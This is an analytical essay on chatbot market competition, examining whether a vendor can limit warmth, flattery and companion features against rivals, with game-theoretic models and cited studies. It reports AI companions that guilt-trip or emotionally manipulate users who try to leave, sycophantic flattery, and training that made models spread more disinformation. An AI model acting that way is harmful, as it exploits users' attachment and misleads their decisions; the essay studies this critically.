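# Whether one AI developer can hold back on warmth and companionship while rivals compete on them

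## What chatbot vendors compete on and what restraint would mean

A chatbot is a program that people write or speak to in ordinary language. Current chatbots run on large language models, which learn from huge collections of text to produce likely replies. The companies that sell them compete on how well the models answer questions, write code and do other work. They also compete on how friendly a model sounds, how readily it agrees, and how much it resembles a friend or a lover. A vendor may come to think that some of this is bad for its users and want to do less of it, but its rivals can keep offering whatever it gives up.

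### The products

General assistants are chatbots that vendors sell mainly for tasks and questions. The largest is OpenAI's ChatGPT, with about 1.2 billion weekly users in December 2026, according to Faisal's *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (2026). Google's Gemini, which comes with Android phones, reached 1 billion users by October, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). The best collection of counts for Meta AI, Grok and Claude is The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*. Meta AI, which is built into WhatsApp and Instagram, had a billion monthly users in May 2025, and Meta has given no total since. Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, had 117 million monthly users in March 2026. Anthropic publishes no count for Claude, but the research firm Sensor Tower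 estimated that it had about 245 million monthly users in May. All these counts are reliable only to an order of magnitude. For May, Sensor Tower put Gemini at 662 million users, while Google put it at 900 million.

Companion chatbots are built around a persistent character and a continuing relationship with the user. On Character.AI, people talk with characters that they or other users have made. *Explaining companion chatbot* (Rijo, 2026) reports that it had more than 20 million monthly users and 18 million characters in May 2026. Replika, on sale since 2017, has millions of active users and gives each one a single companion, who can be a friend, a partner or a spouse. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) describes the companions xAI put inside the Grok app itself, including a character that pushes flirtatious and sexually explicit role-play.

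People do not keep to these categories. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study by the technology commission of Virginia's legislature, cites surveys showing that about half of American adults use chatbots. 25% of all adults use them almost daily, and 14% use them for companionship or emotional support. Among American teenagers, 64% use chatbots. The shares are higher in the United Kingdom, at eight in ten children and two thirds of adults, according to *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), a research page of the communications regulator Ofcom. If the American answers are roughly right, more than a quarter of adults who use chatbots use them for companionship or emotional support, and many of those must be using a general assistant. *AI Companions* (Linthicum, 2026), a report on a Stanford workshop that Anthropic helped to organize, calls companionship "a mode of use, not only a product category".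 So a developer that has never sold a persona still has to decide how its model should talk to lonely people.

### Warmth, sycophancy, candor and engagement

Warmth is friendly, caring or affectionate expression, whether or not what the model says is accurate. Sycophancy is agreement, flattery or support beyond what the facts or the user's interests warrant. Candor is saying what the evidence supports, even when the user would prefer not to hear it.

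A model's warmth and candor can vary independently, as an invented example shows. A user writes: "I'm quitting my job on Friday to sell my candles full time. I've sold eleven so far, mostly to cousins. Isn't it exciting?" A warm and candid model might answer: "It is, and I can see how much you love making them. I'd keep the job past Friday, though, because you've sold mostly to family and don't know yet whether strangers will buy." A warm and sycophantic model might answer: "I'm so proud of you! Most people never dare to follow their heart." A cold but candid model might answer: "Eleven sales, mostly to relatives, are not evidence of demand. Keep the job."

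The cold model and the warm, candid one give the same advice, so a vendor could in principle cut the flattery and keep the friendliness. Experiments could test whether users would appreciate the change.

Engagement is how much people use a product, measured in time, messages, sessions or return visits. It is easy to count, but a vendor can learn little from it about whether people benefited. For example, a candle maker who takes a chatbot's advice and logs off after two minutes adds less engagement than one who spends an hour being congratulated.

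### How vendors earn money

Whether engagement makes a vendor money depends on who pays and for what. Faisal notes that OpenAI had more than 100 million paying subscribers in December 2026, including those on business plans, or about one in twelve of its weekly users. On a flat monthly plan, a heavy user pays the same as a light one but costs more to serve. The vendor needs subscribers to renew, and habit or attachment helps with that. Companion apps depend on attachment more openly. According to Scientific American, they tend to charge $10 to $20 a month for more control over a character's looks, traits or voice. Replika reserves some relationship types, such as partner and spouse, for paying users.

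Advertising is most closely tied to time spent, because every further exchange is another place for an ad. By early 2026, OpenAI had begun testing labeled ads below ChatGPT's replies for American users of its free and Go tiers, according to The Keyword's *ChatGPT hits 900 million weekly active users*. Companion apps have more reason to want advertising, because fewer than 5% of their users subscribe, according to an industry estimate that Rijo cites. Specialist firms already sell ad space inside chatbot conversations.

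In-app purchases are payments for extras inside a phone app, such as a new outfit for a character or more messages. Revenue from them grows with the time people spend in the app if the vendor limits something that heavy users run out of. Spending is rising fast from a low base. According to Rijo's figures, consumers spent $82 million on companion apps in the first half of 2025, and $162.8 million on romantic and adult apps alone in the first half of 2026. Alphabet, Google's parent, took in $127.58 billion in a single quarter of 2026. The companion market is currently too small to be worth much to a company of that size, which is probably more tempted to make its general assistant a little harder to stop using.

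Business customers are the exception, because an employer gains nothing when staff spend longer with a chatbot that flatters them. Businesses pay per user or by the amount of text the model processes. Their bills may grow with use, but that use comes from the work they need done. A vendor that earns more of its income from businesses should therefore lose less by holding back on warmth and companionship, at least directly.

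### What a vendor can hold back

Unilateral restraint means that one vendor chooses to leave out features that raise engagement while its rivals remain free to use them. Naming those features helps because "less engaging" is too vague to promise or check.

| What the vendor holds back | What it does instead | What outsiders can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeable training | Stops rewarding replies in training merely because users liked them | The replies, but not the training data or the targets |
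| Expressions of feeling | Keeps the model from claiming to miss the user or to have had a bad day | Most of it, by talking to the model |
| Romantic or sexual role-play | Refuses it, or limits it to adults | The written policy, and by testing, how well the model keeps to it |
| Proactive messages | Lets the user start each conversation | The messages, but not how the vendor chooses their timing |
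| Pleas not to leave | Lets users say goodbye or delete an account without reproach | Most of it, by trying to leave |
| Access for minors | Sets an age limit and checks it | The limit and the app-store rating, but not how many minors get through |

Several of these are matters of degree. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) split relationship-seeking behavior into human-like cues (humor, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience) and actions that build a bond, such as disclosing more about oneself over time. For their trials they made a steering vector, an adjustment to a model's internal activity that brings out a chosen trait, and used it to induce both kinds together. A vendor with similar tools could reduce such behavior without removing it. Proactive messages also have innocent uses. OpenAI's agent Dots follows up on a user's household expenses without being prompted, which few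 people would consider an attempt to win affection.

Companions that plead with users not to leave are harder to defend. Knox and colleagues cite Replika users who felt guilt and shame at "abandoning" a companion by deleting the account or leaving it idle, and reports of companions that said they were hurt or afraid at the prospect. Current limits on minors' access are weak. The ad-quality firm Deepsee.io found that 60% of 4,346 companion apps carried a store rating open to minors, and those ratings are based on information the vendors supply.

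An outsider can test for pleas in an afternoon. Training is harder to check, because a tester sees only some replies from one account at one time, and a model that stores months of a user's confidences may treat that user differently. JCOTS finds that commercial chatbots lack independent, verifiable safety testing. A Stanford team that studied Character.AI chats could not determine whether the company had changed its moderation or design during the period the chats covered. When a vendor says it has trained its model to flatter less, customers therefore have to take a good deal on trust, as does any rival that might be willing to do the same.

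### Reasons for and against holding back

The newest evidence for restraint comes from *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (2025), published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 American adults who use Character.AI and collected 4,664 chat sessions from 237 of them. At equal intensity of use, people who named companionship as their main purpose reported lower well-being than the rest (a coefficient of −0.48). Among users with other purposes, greater willingness to disclose personal matters was associated with slightly higher well-being (0.08). Among companionship users, that coefficient was 0.38 lower, or about −0.30, so those more willing to confide reported lower well-being. This result is not statistically significant when the researchers identify companionship from users' own descriptions of the relationship, and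 a one-time survey cannot show whether confiding in a chatbot makes people unhappy or unhappy people confide more. Stanford's own announcement, *AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users* (2026), describes some users as feeling lonelier "after" seeking support, which the study's design cannot show. A study led by Aalto University followed people over two years, and HIIT's summary, *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, describes short-term comfort with a possible drift away from human relationships. Part of the case for restraint does not depend on causation. Suicidal thoughts came up in 18% of the high-disclosure conversations that Zhang and colleagues analyzed, and a model built to please users and prolong the chat is poorly suited to respond to someone in that state, whatever the cause.

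Restraint could also take away benefits. Users in the same study credited their chatbots with emotional support, less loneliness and better moods, though some also reported excessive use and dependence. In the survey data, more intensive use overall was associated with higher well-being (0.27), so the negative association is specific to companionship. Linthicum lists other benefits, including room to explore one's identity, low-stakes practice at social skills, and support for people who have no other source of it, but leaves the net effect as an open question. The workshop's participants, who came from vendors, universities and civil society groups, could not agree on how far to restrict erotic role-play for adults or how much intimacy a companion should foster. Some of the dispute was over where protection becomes paternalism. The case for restraint is strongest for dropping chatbots' pleas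 not to leave, which serve the vendor and are hard to see as serving anyone else, and much weaker for making a model cold. This does not settle whether a developer can afford to act on that case.

The question is whether a single developer can keep its models candid or less engaging without losing the market to rivals that are free to do otherwise. One view is that the developer will lose users to whichever product is more pleasant to talk to. Another is that restraint can be profitable, because enough customers will choose, and pay for, a model they can trust. A third is that restraint will last only if an agreement or a law holds every vendor to it.

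## The view that a restrained vendor loses users

If this view is right, a vendor that trains its chatbot to flatter less and not to plead with users who want to log off will either reverse the change or lose users. This would happen even without greed, as long as each vendor tracks its usage and doesn't want it to fall.

### Critics of an engagement race

*Counterfeit Companionship* (Claypool, 2026), from the consumer group Public Citizen, argues that the attention economy, in which companies profit from the time people spend on a product, rewards chatbot vendors for gaining users, keeping them longer and getting them to confide more. A vendor therefore has a strong reason to exploit whatever makes its chatbot hard to stop using.

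Claypool's examples are mostly about haste and tolerance for risk. A lawsuit alleges that OpenAI moved the launch of GPT-4o, a model that later drew complaints for flattery, to May 13, 2024, after learning that Google planned to release a Gemini model the next day. Employees complained that this left one week for safety tests. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg reportedly criticized the staff who built its companions for being too cautious. Neither example involves a vendor that held back and lost users. Replika, a closer example, switched off intimate role-play after Italian authorities began investigating the app. Users complained that their companions seemed "lobotomized", and Replika later restored erotic role-play for some of them. Its customers pressured it into partly reversing the change, but their complaints don't show that users left, and these users were already attached to their companions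 before the change.

*Uses and Abuses of Chatbot Companionship* (Psychiatric Times, 2026), by Frances, a psychiatrist, and Noorily, who writes about AI, describes countless startups in "a race to the bottom". Frances and Noorily contrast Character.AI, which has set limits for users under 18, with less scrupulous competitors. But they hope other companies will copy Character.AI, so they can't think restraint is hopeless. In *The Attachment Economy Is Here. We’re Not Ready*, the nonprofit Center for Humane Technology wants companions that are never more engaging than real people, and accepts that they would be less profitable and less "sticky".

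Linthicum asks vendors to resist the incentive to maximize engagement. If the critics are right about that incentive, a vendor that resists it will lose users to vendors that don't.

### The comparison with social media

Most of these critics reason from social media, where companies earn more from advertising the longer people stay, and so tune their feeds to keep them there. According to *Friend or Tool?*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, friendliness likewise raises engagement and revenue for chatbots. The blogger Sean Goedecke calls flattery the chatbot equivalent of the doomscrolling feed and expects the incentive to flatter to persist even if OpenAI tones down GPT-4o. In Platformer's *How chatbots could spark the next big mental health crisis*, Casey Newton expects chatbots to hold people's attention even better than feeds do, because they adapt to each user,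 speak in realistic voices and affirm almost everything. Some of the tactics are also familiar from social media. Lila Shroff of The Atlantic, quoted in NextDraft's *All Talk and No Trousers*, clicked through the profiles of 20 chatbots on Instagram, and all 20 sent a message first.

Claypool cites average use of up to 93 minutes a day on Character.AI, 18 minutes more than on TikTok. The Star's *AI chatbots want you hooked* (2025) reports that Artem Rodichev, who founded the companion company Ex-Human, said people spent longer with its chatbots than on Instagram, YouTube or TikTok, though as the founder he has an incentive to say so. People who install a companion app are also self-selected, so their hours are weak evidence of how much time a general assistant could gain by becoming warmer.

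Someone who quits Instagram leaves friends behind, which gives some protection to a social network that decides to be less addictive. A restrained chatbot vendor has less of this protection because most chatbot conversations involve nobody else. On the other hand, an extra hour of chat uses computing power that the vendor has to pay for, while an extra hour of scrolling costs a social network very little. People can easily use four social networks in an evening, but many may want only one chatbot as a confidant.

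### A prisoner's dilemma

The race has the form of a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had. In the table, two vendors each decide whether to hold back or push engagement. The profits are invented, and the first number in each cell is vendor A's.

| | B holds back | B pushes engagement |
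|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 10, 10 | 5, 13 |
| A pushes engagement | 13, 5 | 8, 8 |

If B holds back, A earns 13 by pushing and 10 by holding back. If B pushes, A earns 8 by pushing and 5 by holding back. A therefore earns 3 more by pushing, whatever B does. B faces the same choice, so both push and earn 8 each, although they would earn 10 each if both held back.

The dilemma depends on total profit falling, from 20 to 18 when one vendor pushes and to 16 when both do. If pushing only moved users from one vendor to the other, two pushing vendors would still earn 10 each, the same as if neither pushed, regardless of how their users felt. Anyone who applies this table to chatbots has to explain where the lost profit goes. Vendors could spend it on building the features or on lawsuits, or lose it when people give up on chatbots altogether. The table also describes a single round, and vendors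 that compete repeatedly or can make agreements may do better.

Vendors can end up pushing users without deciding to. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, to win over an audience with sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts. In each round, 20 simulated people compared two messages, and the researchers trained the model on the one most of them preferred. They did this for each kind of message, then checked the results for harmful content, which rose in nine of ten combinations of model and type of harm. After the more elaborate of two training methods, Qwen's social media posts beat the untrained model's about 57.5% of the time, and the share containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. Human judges also preferred a trained model's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons.

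The effect wasn't uniform, since disinformation in Llama's posts fell from 7.78% to 5.53% under the same method. Most of the harms also stayed rare, and El and Zou studied pitches and posts rather than companionship. Still, the experiment shows that selecting for approval can make a model less honest without anyone asking for it. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) takes up the separate question of whether competition has made chatbots more sycophantic, comparing 54 models from eight companies.

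### Ichihashi and Kim's model of addictive platforms

The payoff table assumes that users reward the vendor that pushes warmth and companionship. In *Addictive Platforms*, Ichihashi and Kim (2022) derive that result from what users want, but they also find conditions under which competition has the opposite effect. They had social networks and online games in mind, but their model also applies to chatbots.

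The game runs in this order:

1. Every vendor chooses the addictiveness of its service, d, which can be zero or more. The user sees these choices.
2. The user decides which services to join, and may join any number of them.
3. The user divides attention among them, giving an amount a to each. The total cannot exceed a cap, A, and attention may also have a cost, such as lost work or sleep.

Joining is free, and a vendor earns an amount equal to the attention it receives.

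Addictiveness, d, is defined here by two effects. A higher d lowers the user's utility for any given amount of attention, so the service is less worth joining. But it also raises the marginal utility of attention, which is the benefit of spending one more minute. For example, a companion that sulks when its user has been away is worse to have than one that doesn't, but for someone who already has it, spending ten more minutes soothing it makes more difference.

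Ichihashi and Kim suggest habit formation as one way this could happen. People judge their present use of a service against their past use. A more addictive service raises that baseline, so a person needs more time on it to feel as well off as before. The person's long-run self decides which services to join, knowing that a more impulsive self will later decide how long to stay.

Companion apps offer an example of a feature that works only after users have joined. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) describes a working paper, co-written by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School, on how these apps reply when users say goodbye. Many replied with emotional manipulation. Users then stayed longer and wrote more, and in some cases engagement after the goodbye was up to 14 times as high.

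Competition can push d down or up. A user with several services loses little by refusing one of them, so each vendor has to keep d low enough that its service is worth joining. But once the user has joined, a vendor with a higher d draws attention away from its rivals, which Ichihashi and Kim call business stealing. In equilibrium, each vendor raises d until the user is indifferent between keeping its service and dropping it. With two or more vendors, d cannot be zero in equilibrium, because the user would then strictly prefer to have every service, and any vendor could raise d a little and take some of the user's attention from its rivals without losing the user.

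Whether competition makes things better or worse depends mainly on how scarce attention is. Ichihashi and Kim illustrate this with a utility of 1 − exp(−(a − d)) from each service and an attention cost of 0.5 per unit. Solving their example for two values of the cap gives these results:

| Attention cap | d with one vendor | User's net utility | d with two vendors | User's net utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
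| 0.5 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

With a cap of 0.5, a lone vendor already gets all the user's attention. It gains nothing by raising d, and Ichihashi and Kim assume that it then chooses the d that is best for the user. Two vendors each raise d to take attention from the other, which leaves the user worse off. With a cap of 1, a lone vendor raises d to capture the user's spare attention, until its service is barely worth having. If one of two vendors did that, the user would drop it and spend the time on the other. The critics' account therefore holds up better when attention is scarce.

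### What restraint costs in a worked example

Take two chatbots with the same utility function, a total of 4 units of attention and an attention cost small enough to ignore. The user gets the most by making the last minute on each chatbot equally valuable, which means that a − d must be the same for both. Since the two amounts of attention add up to 4, the first vendor receives

a1 = (4 + d1 − d2) / 2.

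Each unit of addictiveness that a vendor adds brings it half a unit of attention, all of it from the rival.

In a symmetric equilibrium each vendor receives 2 units, and the user is indifferent between having both chatbots and having only one:

2 × [1 − exp(−(2 − d))] = 1 − exp(−(4 − d)).

The solution is a d of about 1.38, which gives the user a total utility of about 0.93. If both vendors chose zero, they would still receive 2 units each, and the user's utility would be about 1.73. A lone vendor's chatbot with a d of zero would give the user 0.98, so the user is slightly worse off with two competing chatbots.

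Now let one vendor hold back alone.

| Situation | Restrained vendor's share of attention | User's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Both at d ≈ 1.38 | 50% (no vendor holds back) | 0.93 |
| One drops to 0, the rival stays at 1.38 | 33% | 1.46 |
| The rival readjusts to d ≈ 2.65 | 17% | 0.98 |
| Both at 0 | 50% | 1.73 |

At first the restraint helps the user a lot. But the restrained chatbot now needs little time to be useful, so the user has more time to spend elsewhere, and the rival can raise d to about 2.65 before the user would rather drop the rival. By then the restrained vendor has lost two thirds of its attention, and the user has gained only about 0.05. This would discourage a developer that holds back for its users' sake, since the rival undoes nearly all of the good.

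However, the user in this example never deletes the restrained chatbot, which remains useful but is rarely opened. The vendor keeps the user but loses usage time, and whether that costs it money depends on how it charges.

### When addictiveness costs the vendors something

In the worked example, raising addictiveness (d) is free, so the two vendors earn the same when both set d at 1.38 as when both set it at zero. Only the user loses, so the example is not yet a prisoner's dilemma. Ichihashi and Kim extend the model by making vendors pay for addictiveness, for instance by investing in technology.

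Suppose that in the two-chatbot example a vendor pays d²/2 to make its chatbot more addictive. Each extra unit of d still brings in half a unit of attention but now has a marginal cost of d, so each vendor chooses d = 0.5 whatever its rival does. Each then earns 1.875, compared with 2 if both chose zero, and the difference is what each spent on making its chatbot more addictive. If only one vendor chooses 0.5, it earns 2.125 and its restrained rival earns 1.75. These payoffs have the same order as the invented ones, with 2 in place of 10.

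In the general version, if making products addictive costs enough, competing vendors make them more addictive than they would if they chose the level jointly, even when attention is plentiful. A common cap at that joint level would then raise every vendor's profit. Legal liability that grows with addictiveness could have the same effect as investment costs, although Ichihashi and Kim don't discuss it.

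The restrained vendor also loses less in the extension, where it keeps about 44% of the user's attention, compared with 17% in the costless version. The user and the restrained vendor behave the same way in both versions, so the whole difference comes from how far the rival finds it worthwhile to push. The model therefore supports the claim that a restrained vendor loses attention, but it doesn't show whether the loss would be ruinous or minor.

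### How well the assumptions fit chatbots

Most chatbot use can reasonably be described as free. Few of ChatGPT's users pay, and most companion apps are free at first, according to Psychiatric Times. The link between attention and revenue is weaker, but most of Ichihashi and Kim's results hold as long as revenue rises with attention, even if not proportionally. Advertising meets that condition, and so do the selfies and cosmetic items that Replika and Nomi sell through in-app currencies, as Platformer describes. Long conversations can also yield training data and material for targeting ads. Flat subscriptions fit badly because heavy use brings in no extra revenue, and in Ichihashi and Kim's paper, vendors that earn only a fixed price choose zero addictiveness. Charles River Associates' *Three Bets on AIs Future* (2026) describes Claude as a premium niche product that earns far more per user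 than its larger rivals, which would be hard to explain if revenue simply followed attention.

The assumption that users see d before joining is doubtful. Users don't learn how a companion handles goodbyes until they try to leave, and a vendor can change its model after people have grown used to it. If users cannot see d, a restrained vendor is worse off than the assumption implies, because its rivals can raise d without deterring anyone and it attracts no one by lowering d. That leaves little to limit business stealing, though reviews and news coverage must correct some of this over time.

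The assumption that users have a fixed budget of attention is only partly realistic. Days have 24 hours, but ChatGPT's weekly audience has grown by about half since it passed 800 million in 2025, and chatbots can take time from search engines, television and other people. While the market is growing, vendors can gain users without taking them from each other. A looser budget makes the user's freedom to refuse a bad service matter more, unless addictiveness is costly enough for the race to return. A vendor that lowers d still gets less attention than it could have had, but less of the attention it gives up goes to a rival.

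Much also depends on whether the user can join several services. Ichihashi and Kim note that if the user could join only one, it would have a d of zero. In the worked example, someone choosing a single chatbot would get 0.98 from the restrained vendor and 0.93 from a rival at 1.38, so the restrained vendor would win all of the attention. The model fits people who keep two or three assistants for different jobs but not a person devoted to one companion, although that person may have chosen the companion before finding out how it behaves.

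The theory may fit warmth itself worst, because it is about features that make a service less worth joining, such as pleas not to leave, and many people choose a chatbot because it is warm. Ichihashi and Kim also analyze features that raise both the value of joining and the pull of staying, and find that competition improves the service in that case. A vendor that left out such a feature would still lose users, simply because its product was worse.

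Sycophancy falls somewhere in between. Schneier (2026), in *AI Chatbots and Trust*, quotes research arguing that vendors have had little incentive to reduce it because users prefer it and it drives engagement, even though it can weaken users' ability to correct themselves. Users want flattery when they choose a chatbot, so a vendor that cuts it can't count on attracting them the way a less addictive vendor does in the model. The view that restraint loses users is therefore more persuasive about cutting flattery than about cutting pleas not to leave, which users would presumably avoid if they knew about them in advance.

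Finally, the model uses a single user to represent everyone, so a vendor has no separate group of customers to turn to, whereas real customers want different things. Goedecke argues that OpenAI had a financial reason to make GPT-4o flattering, because it was a mass-market model, and a reason not to do the same with o3, which it built for professionals who wanted help with code and research.

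## The view that restraint can pay

If customers want different things, a restrained vendor can lose the people who like flattery and still do well from those who don't. Someone who pays for a chatbot to check a contract or debug a program could lose money if the answer is wrong, and flattery makes the answer worse, so that customer may pay extra for candor. Candor may also be hard for rivals to copy, because a vendor that has built its business on long, pleasant conversations would upset its existing users by changing its product, as Replika did.

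### Two vendors on a line

In 1929 the economist Harold Hotelling worked out where two sellers would place themselves if customers were spread along a street. The same reasoning applies to tastes. In a chatbot version, users are spread evenly along a line from 0, where they want pure candor, to 1, where they want pure warmth, and each vendor picks a point on it. A real model can be both warm and candid, so the line fits only cases where a vendor must give up some of one to get more of the other.

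If both chatbots are free, each user picks the nearer one. A vendor at 0.2 with a rival at 0.5 gets everyone to the left of the midpoint, 0.35, which is 35% of users. But if the rival moves to just right of 0.2, it gets about 80% and the restrained vendor keeps about 20%. If both vendors can move, each has a reason to move toward the other until they meet at 0.5, where they split the users equally and neither gains by moving away.

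A restrained vendor that keeps its position therefore loses users, but it may still get some of what it wanted. The rival that adopts a similar position offers the other 80% of users a chatbot almost as candid as the restrained vendor's. A developer that cares more about how people are treated than about its market share might accept that outcome.

The restrained vendor also does better with two rivals than with one. If it stays at 0.2 and both rivals choose their positions freely, they settle at about 0.73 with 27% of users each, and the restrained vendor keeps 47%. A rival that moved next to it would gain nothing, because the other rival would then be the only vendor at the warm end.

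All these shares depend on users' tastes being evenly spread. If the number of users instead rises steadily from zero at the candid end to a maximum at the warm end, the restrained vendor's 35% share shrinks to about 12%, and its 20% share to 4%.

### What changes when vendors charge

Now let each vendor also set a monthly price, and suppose that a user's dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance to the vendor. In this example it is $20 times the squared distance, so a user half the line away from a vendor is $5 a month worse off than one who gets an exact match. If the vendors sit at x1 and x2 and charge p1 and p2, the user who is indifferent between them is at

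x = (x1 + x2) / 2 + (p2 − p1) / (40 × (x2 − x1)).

When the vendors are close together, x2 − x1 is small, and a slight price cut wins over many users. The vendors therefore undercut each other until they earn almost nothing. The table keeps the restrained vendor at 0.2 and leaves out the cost of running the chatbots.

| Rival's position | Restrained vendor's share if both are free | Its share if both charge | Its monthly revenue per 100 users in the market | Rival's revenue |
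|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just above 0.2 | 20% | 40% | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
| 0.5 | 35% | 45% | $243 | $363 |
| 1 | 60% | 53% | $910 | $697 |

In 1979 d'Aspremont, Gabszewicz and Thisse proved that, under these assumptions, two vendors that compete on price move to opposite ends of the line. At 0 and 1, each charges $20 and earns $1,000 per 100 users. The restrained vendor would thus earn more by becoming even more candid, which in theory is a strong commercial argument for restraint.

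The result depends on dissatisfaction rising with the square of distance. D'Aspremont and colleagues also showed that in Hotelling's original version, where dissatisfaction rises in proportion to distance, no stable prices exist when the sellers are too close together.

A subscription vendor has a reason to differ from its rivals, because being different helps it protect its price. A vendor funded by advertising has no price to protect, so it gains nothing from being different and wants to offer whatever reaches the most people. Many vendors rely on both subscriptions and ads. OpenAI, which sells subscriptions and shows ads on its cheaper tiers, has some reason to differ from rivals and some reason to seek the largest audience.

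However, the argument weakens if only the restrained vendor charges. Against a free rival at 0.5, it earns the most by charging $2.10, which keeps 17.5% of users and brings in about $37 per 100 users in the market. If the free rival takes a position right next to it, nearly all its users leave. A paid chatbot that competes with free ones therefore needs something besides candor that the free ones can't easily match, such as a more capable model.

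### Vendors that earn only from prices

Hotelling's line represents what users like, but leaves out features that keep people using a chatbot against their own interests. Ichihashi and Kim cover these in a second version of their model, in which vendors charge users to join and earn nothing from their attention. Every vendor then sets addictiveness to zero, because it would bring in no money and would make the service worth less to users. Each vendor's price equals the value its service adds to the others the user has.

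Ichihashi and Kim suggest that a vendor could commit to less addictive features by charging users. This would help because outsiders can't inspect a chatbot's training but can usually see how its vendor gets paid.

But users may be worse off with paid, harmless services than with free, addictive ones. Ichihashi and Kim prove that this is the case when there are two or more vendors, the total amount of attention is fixed, and giving attention doesn't reduce the user's utility. The table illustrates the size of the difference using the earlier example of two chatbots sharing 4 units of attention, with prices in the same units as utility.

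| How the vendors earn money | Addictiveness | Price | User's utility after paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both from attention | 1.38 each | Free | 0.93 |
| Both from prices | 0 each | 0.75 each | 0.23 |
| One from prices, one from attention | 0 and 2.65 | 0.24 for the restrained one | 0.74 |

With two paid chatbots, the user gets services worth 1.73 and pays 1.50 for them. The vendors keep the gain from better quality. This is a reason to doubt that subscriptions are good for users, but it doesn't weaken the case that restraint can be profitable.

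The last row shows the case a restrained developer would face. Ichihashi and Kim don't analyze it, but it follows from their assumptions. As before, the free rival responds by becoming more addictive, which makes the paid chatbot worth less to the user. The paid chatbot's vendor can charge only about a third of what it could if the rival also relied on prices, but it still earns something from a user who gives it 17% of their attention. The vendor does better here than on Hotelling's line because the user can keep both chatbots.

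The model doesn't match real subscriptions perfectly, because it assumes that the user pays once, with full information. Real subscribers keep deciding whether to renew, so a vendor such as Replika can still profit from their attachment.

### Choosing among imperfect vendors

Users might also get candid advice from AI providers that would rather not give it. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) models a user, Alice, who has to make a decision and can consult several providers that know things she doesn't. Each provider has its own preferences about what she does. The providers commit to how their models will converse, Alice learns how each model behaves, and then she uses them as well as she can.

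The main condition is that some mixture of the providers' preferences comes close to Alice's own:

Alice's utility ≈ w1U1 + w2U2 + … + wkUk + c.

Here U1 to Uk are the providers' utilities, the weights w are zero or positive and add up to at most 1, and c is a constant. No single provider has to want what Alice wants. Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor who consults medical models sponsored by different drug companies. Every sponsor wants patients to do well but also wants to sell its own drugs. The biases cancel when averaged over all the sponsors, leaving the doctor's aim.

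They prove three results for this setting:

- If a perfectly aligned model could lead Alice to her best decision, she also reaches it in every equilibrium among the misaligned providers.
- If Alice simply reports her beliefs truthfully and chooses somewhat imperfectly, she still does nearly as well as with an aligned model, provided that such a model could teach her roughly how good each option is.
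- If she tries out all the providers and then uses only the best one, she does nearly as well without any further assumption about how information is distributed.

The third result is closest to how someone might choose a chatbot. A provider that withholds useful information risks losing Alice, and any influence over her decision, to a more helpful one.

Whether this carries over to warmth and companionship depends on whether the vendors' biases cancel. In the drug example they do, because one company's sale is another's lost sale. But if every vendor wants Alice to spend more time chatting, any weighted average of their preferences will still include that one. The condition would hold if at least one vendor had no stake in her time and otherwise wanted what she wants, so one restrained vendor could be enough to protect her.

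Collina and colleagues also tested whether mixtures of models match people's preferences better than single models do. They had a language model judge 1,000 ethical scenarios, using one prompt to represent the human and up to 100 rewordings of it to represent imperfect AI models. The best mixture matched the "human" substantially better than any single model did. They found the same with movie ratings and real answers to opinion polls. But rewording a prompt produces errors in many directions, which are relatively easy to average out. A bias caused by a commercial incentive that every vendor shares would be much harder to remove this way.

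*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that considers many users, compares providers that can tailor their model to each user with providers that must offer everyone the same one. It assumes Weak Market Alignment, which means that each provider's preferences split roughly into a separate part for each user, and that some positive mixture of the providers' parts for a given user comes close to that user's own preferences. Under this assumption, every user with access to tailored models does nearly as well as with an aligned provider that knows only what all the providers know.

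The same condition isn't enough when each provider offers one model to everyone. Collina and colleagues construct an equilibrium in which users learn almost nothing of value from the models, because a provider may withhold information from everyone to avoid what a few people would do with it. A stronger condition, that some providers' preferences are mixtures of their users' preferences, restores the guarantee under further assumptions.

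This makes personalization look better than it does in most writing about companions, which treats a chatbot's memory of someone's confidences as a way to keep that person using it. The difference comes from competition. Collina and colleagues cite earlier work in which a lone sender uses private messages to exploit each receiver individually. A person who no longer considers any other companion is in much the same position as those receivers.

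Both papers also assume that users can tell which model serves them best. Someone who judges a model by how pleasant it is may choose a flattering one and stay with it. The providers in both papers also care about what users do, not about market share, so the theorems show that competition can serve users well, but not that the most candid vendor will make money.

### What Anthropic and Microsoft have promised

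Anthropic announced in February 2026 that Claude would stay free of advertising. It argued that ads would give it a reason to maximize the time people spend with Claude, when the most useful conversation may be a short one. A month earlier, it had published a constitution describing how Claude should behave, which says Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about the user is. The promise on advertising seems to have held. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, and Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, found no ad tier, sponsored answers or sign of plans for either in the filing.

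Microsoft's promises concern companionship more directly. In August 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, chief executive of Microsoft AI, published an essay arguing that companies should build AI for people and should not make it seem to be a person. He worried that systems that appear conscious would lead users to believe the systems have feelings or deserve rights. That October he said Microsoft would not offer simulated erotica. Those limits still allow ordinary warmth and flattery, and an executive's public statement is easier to abandon than a contract with customers.

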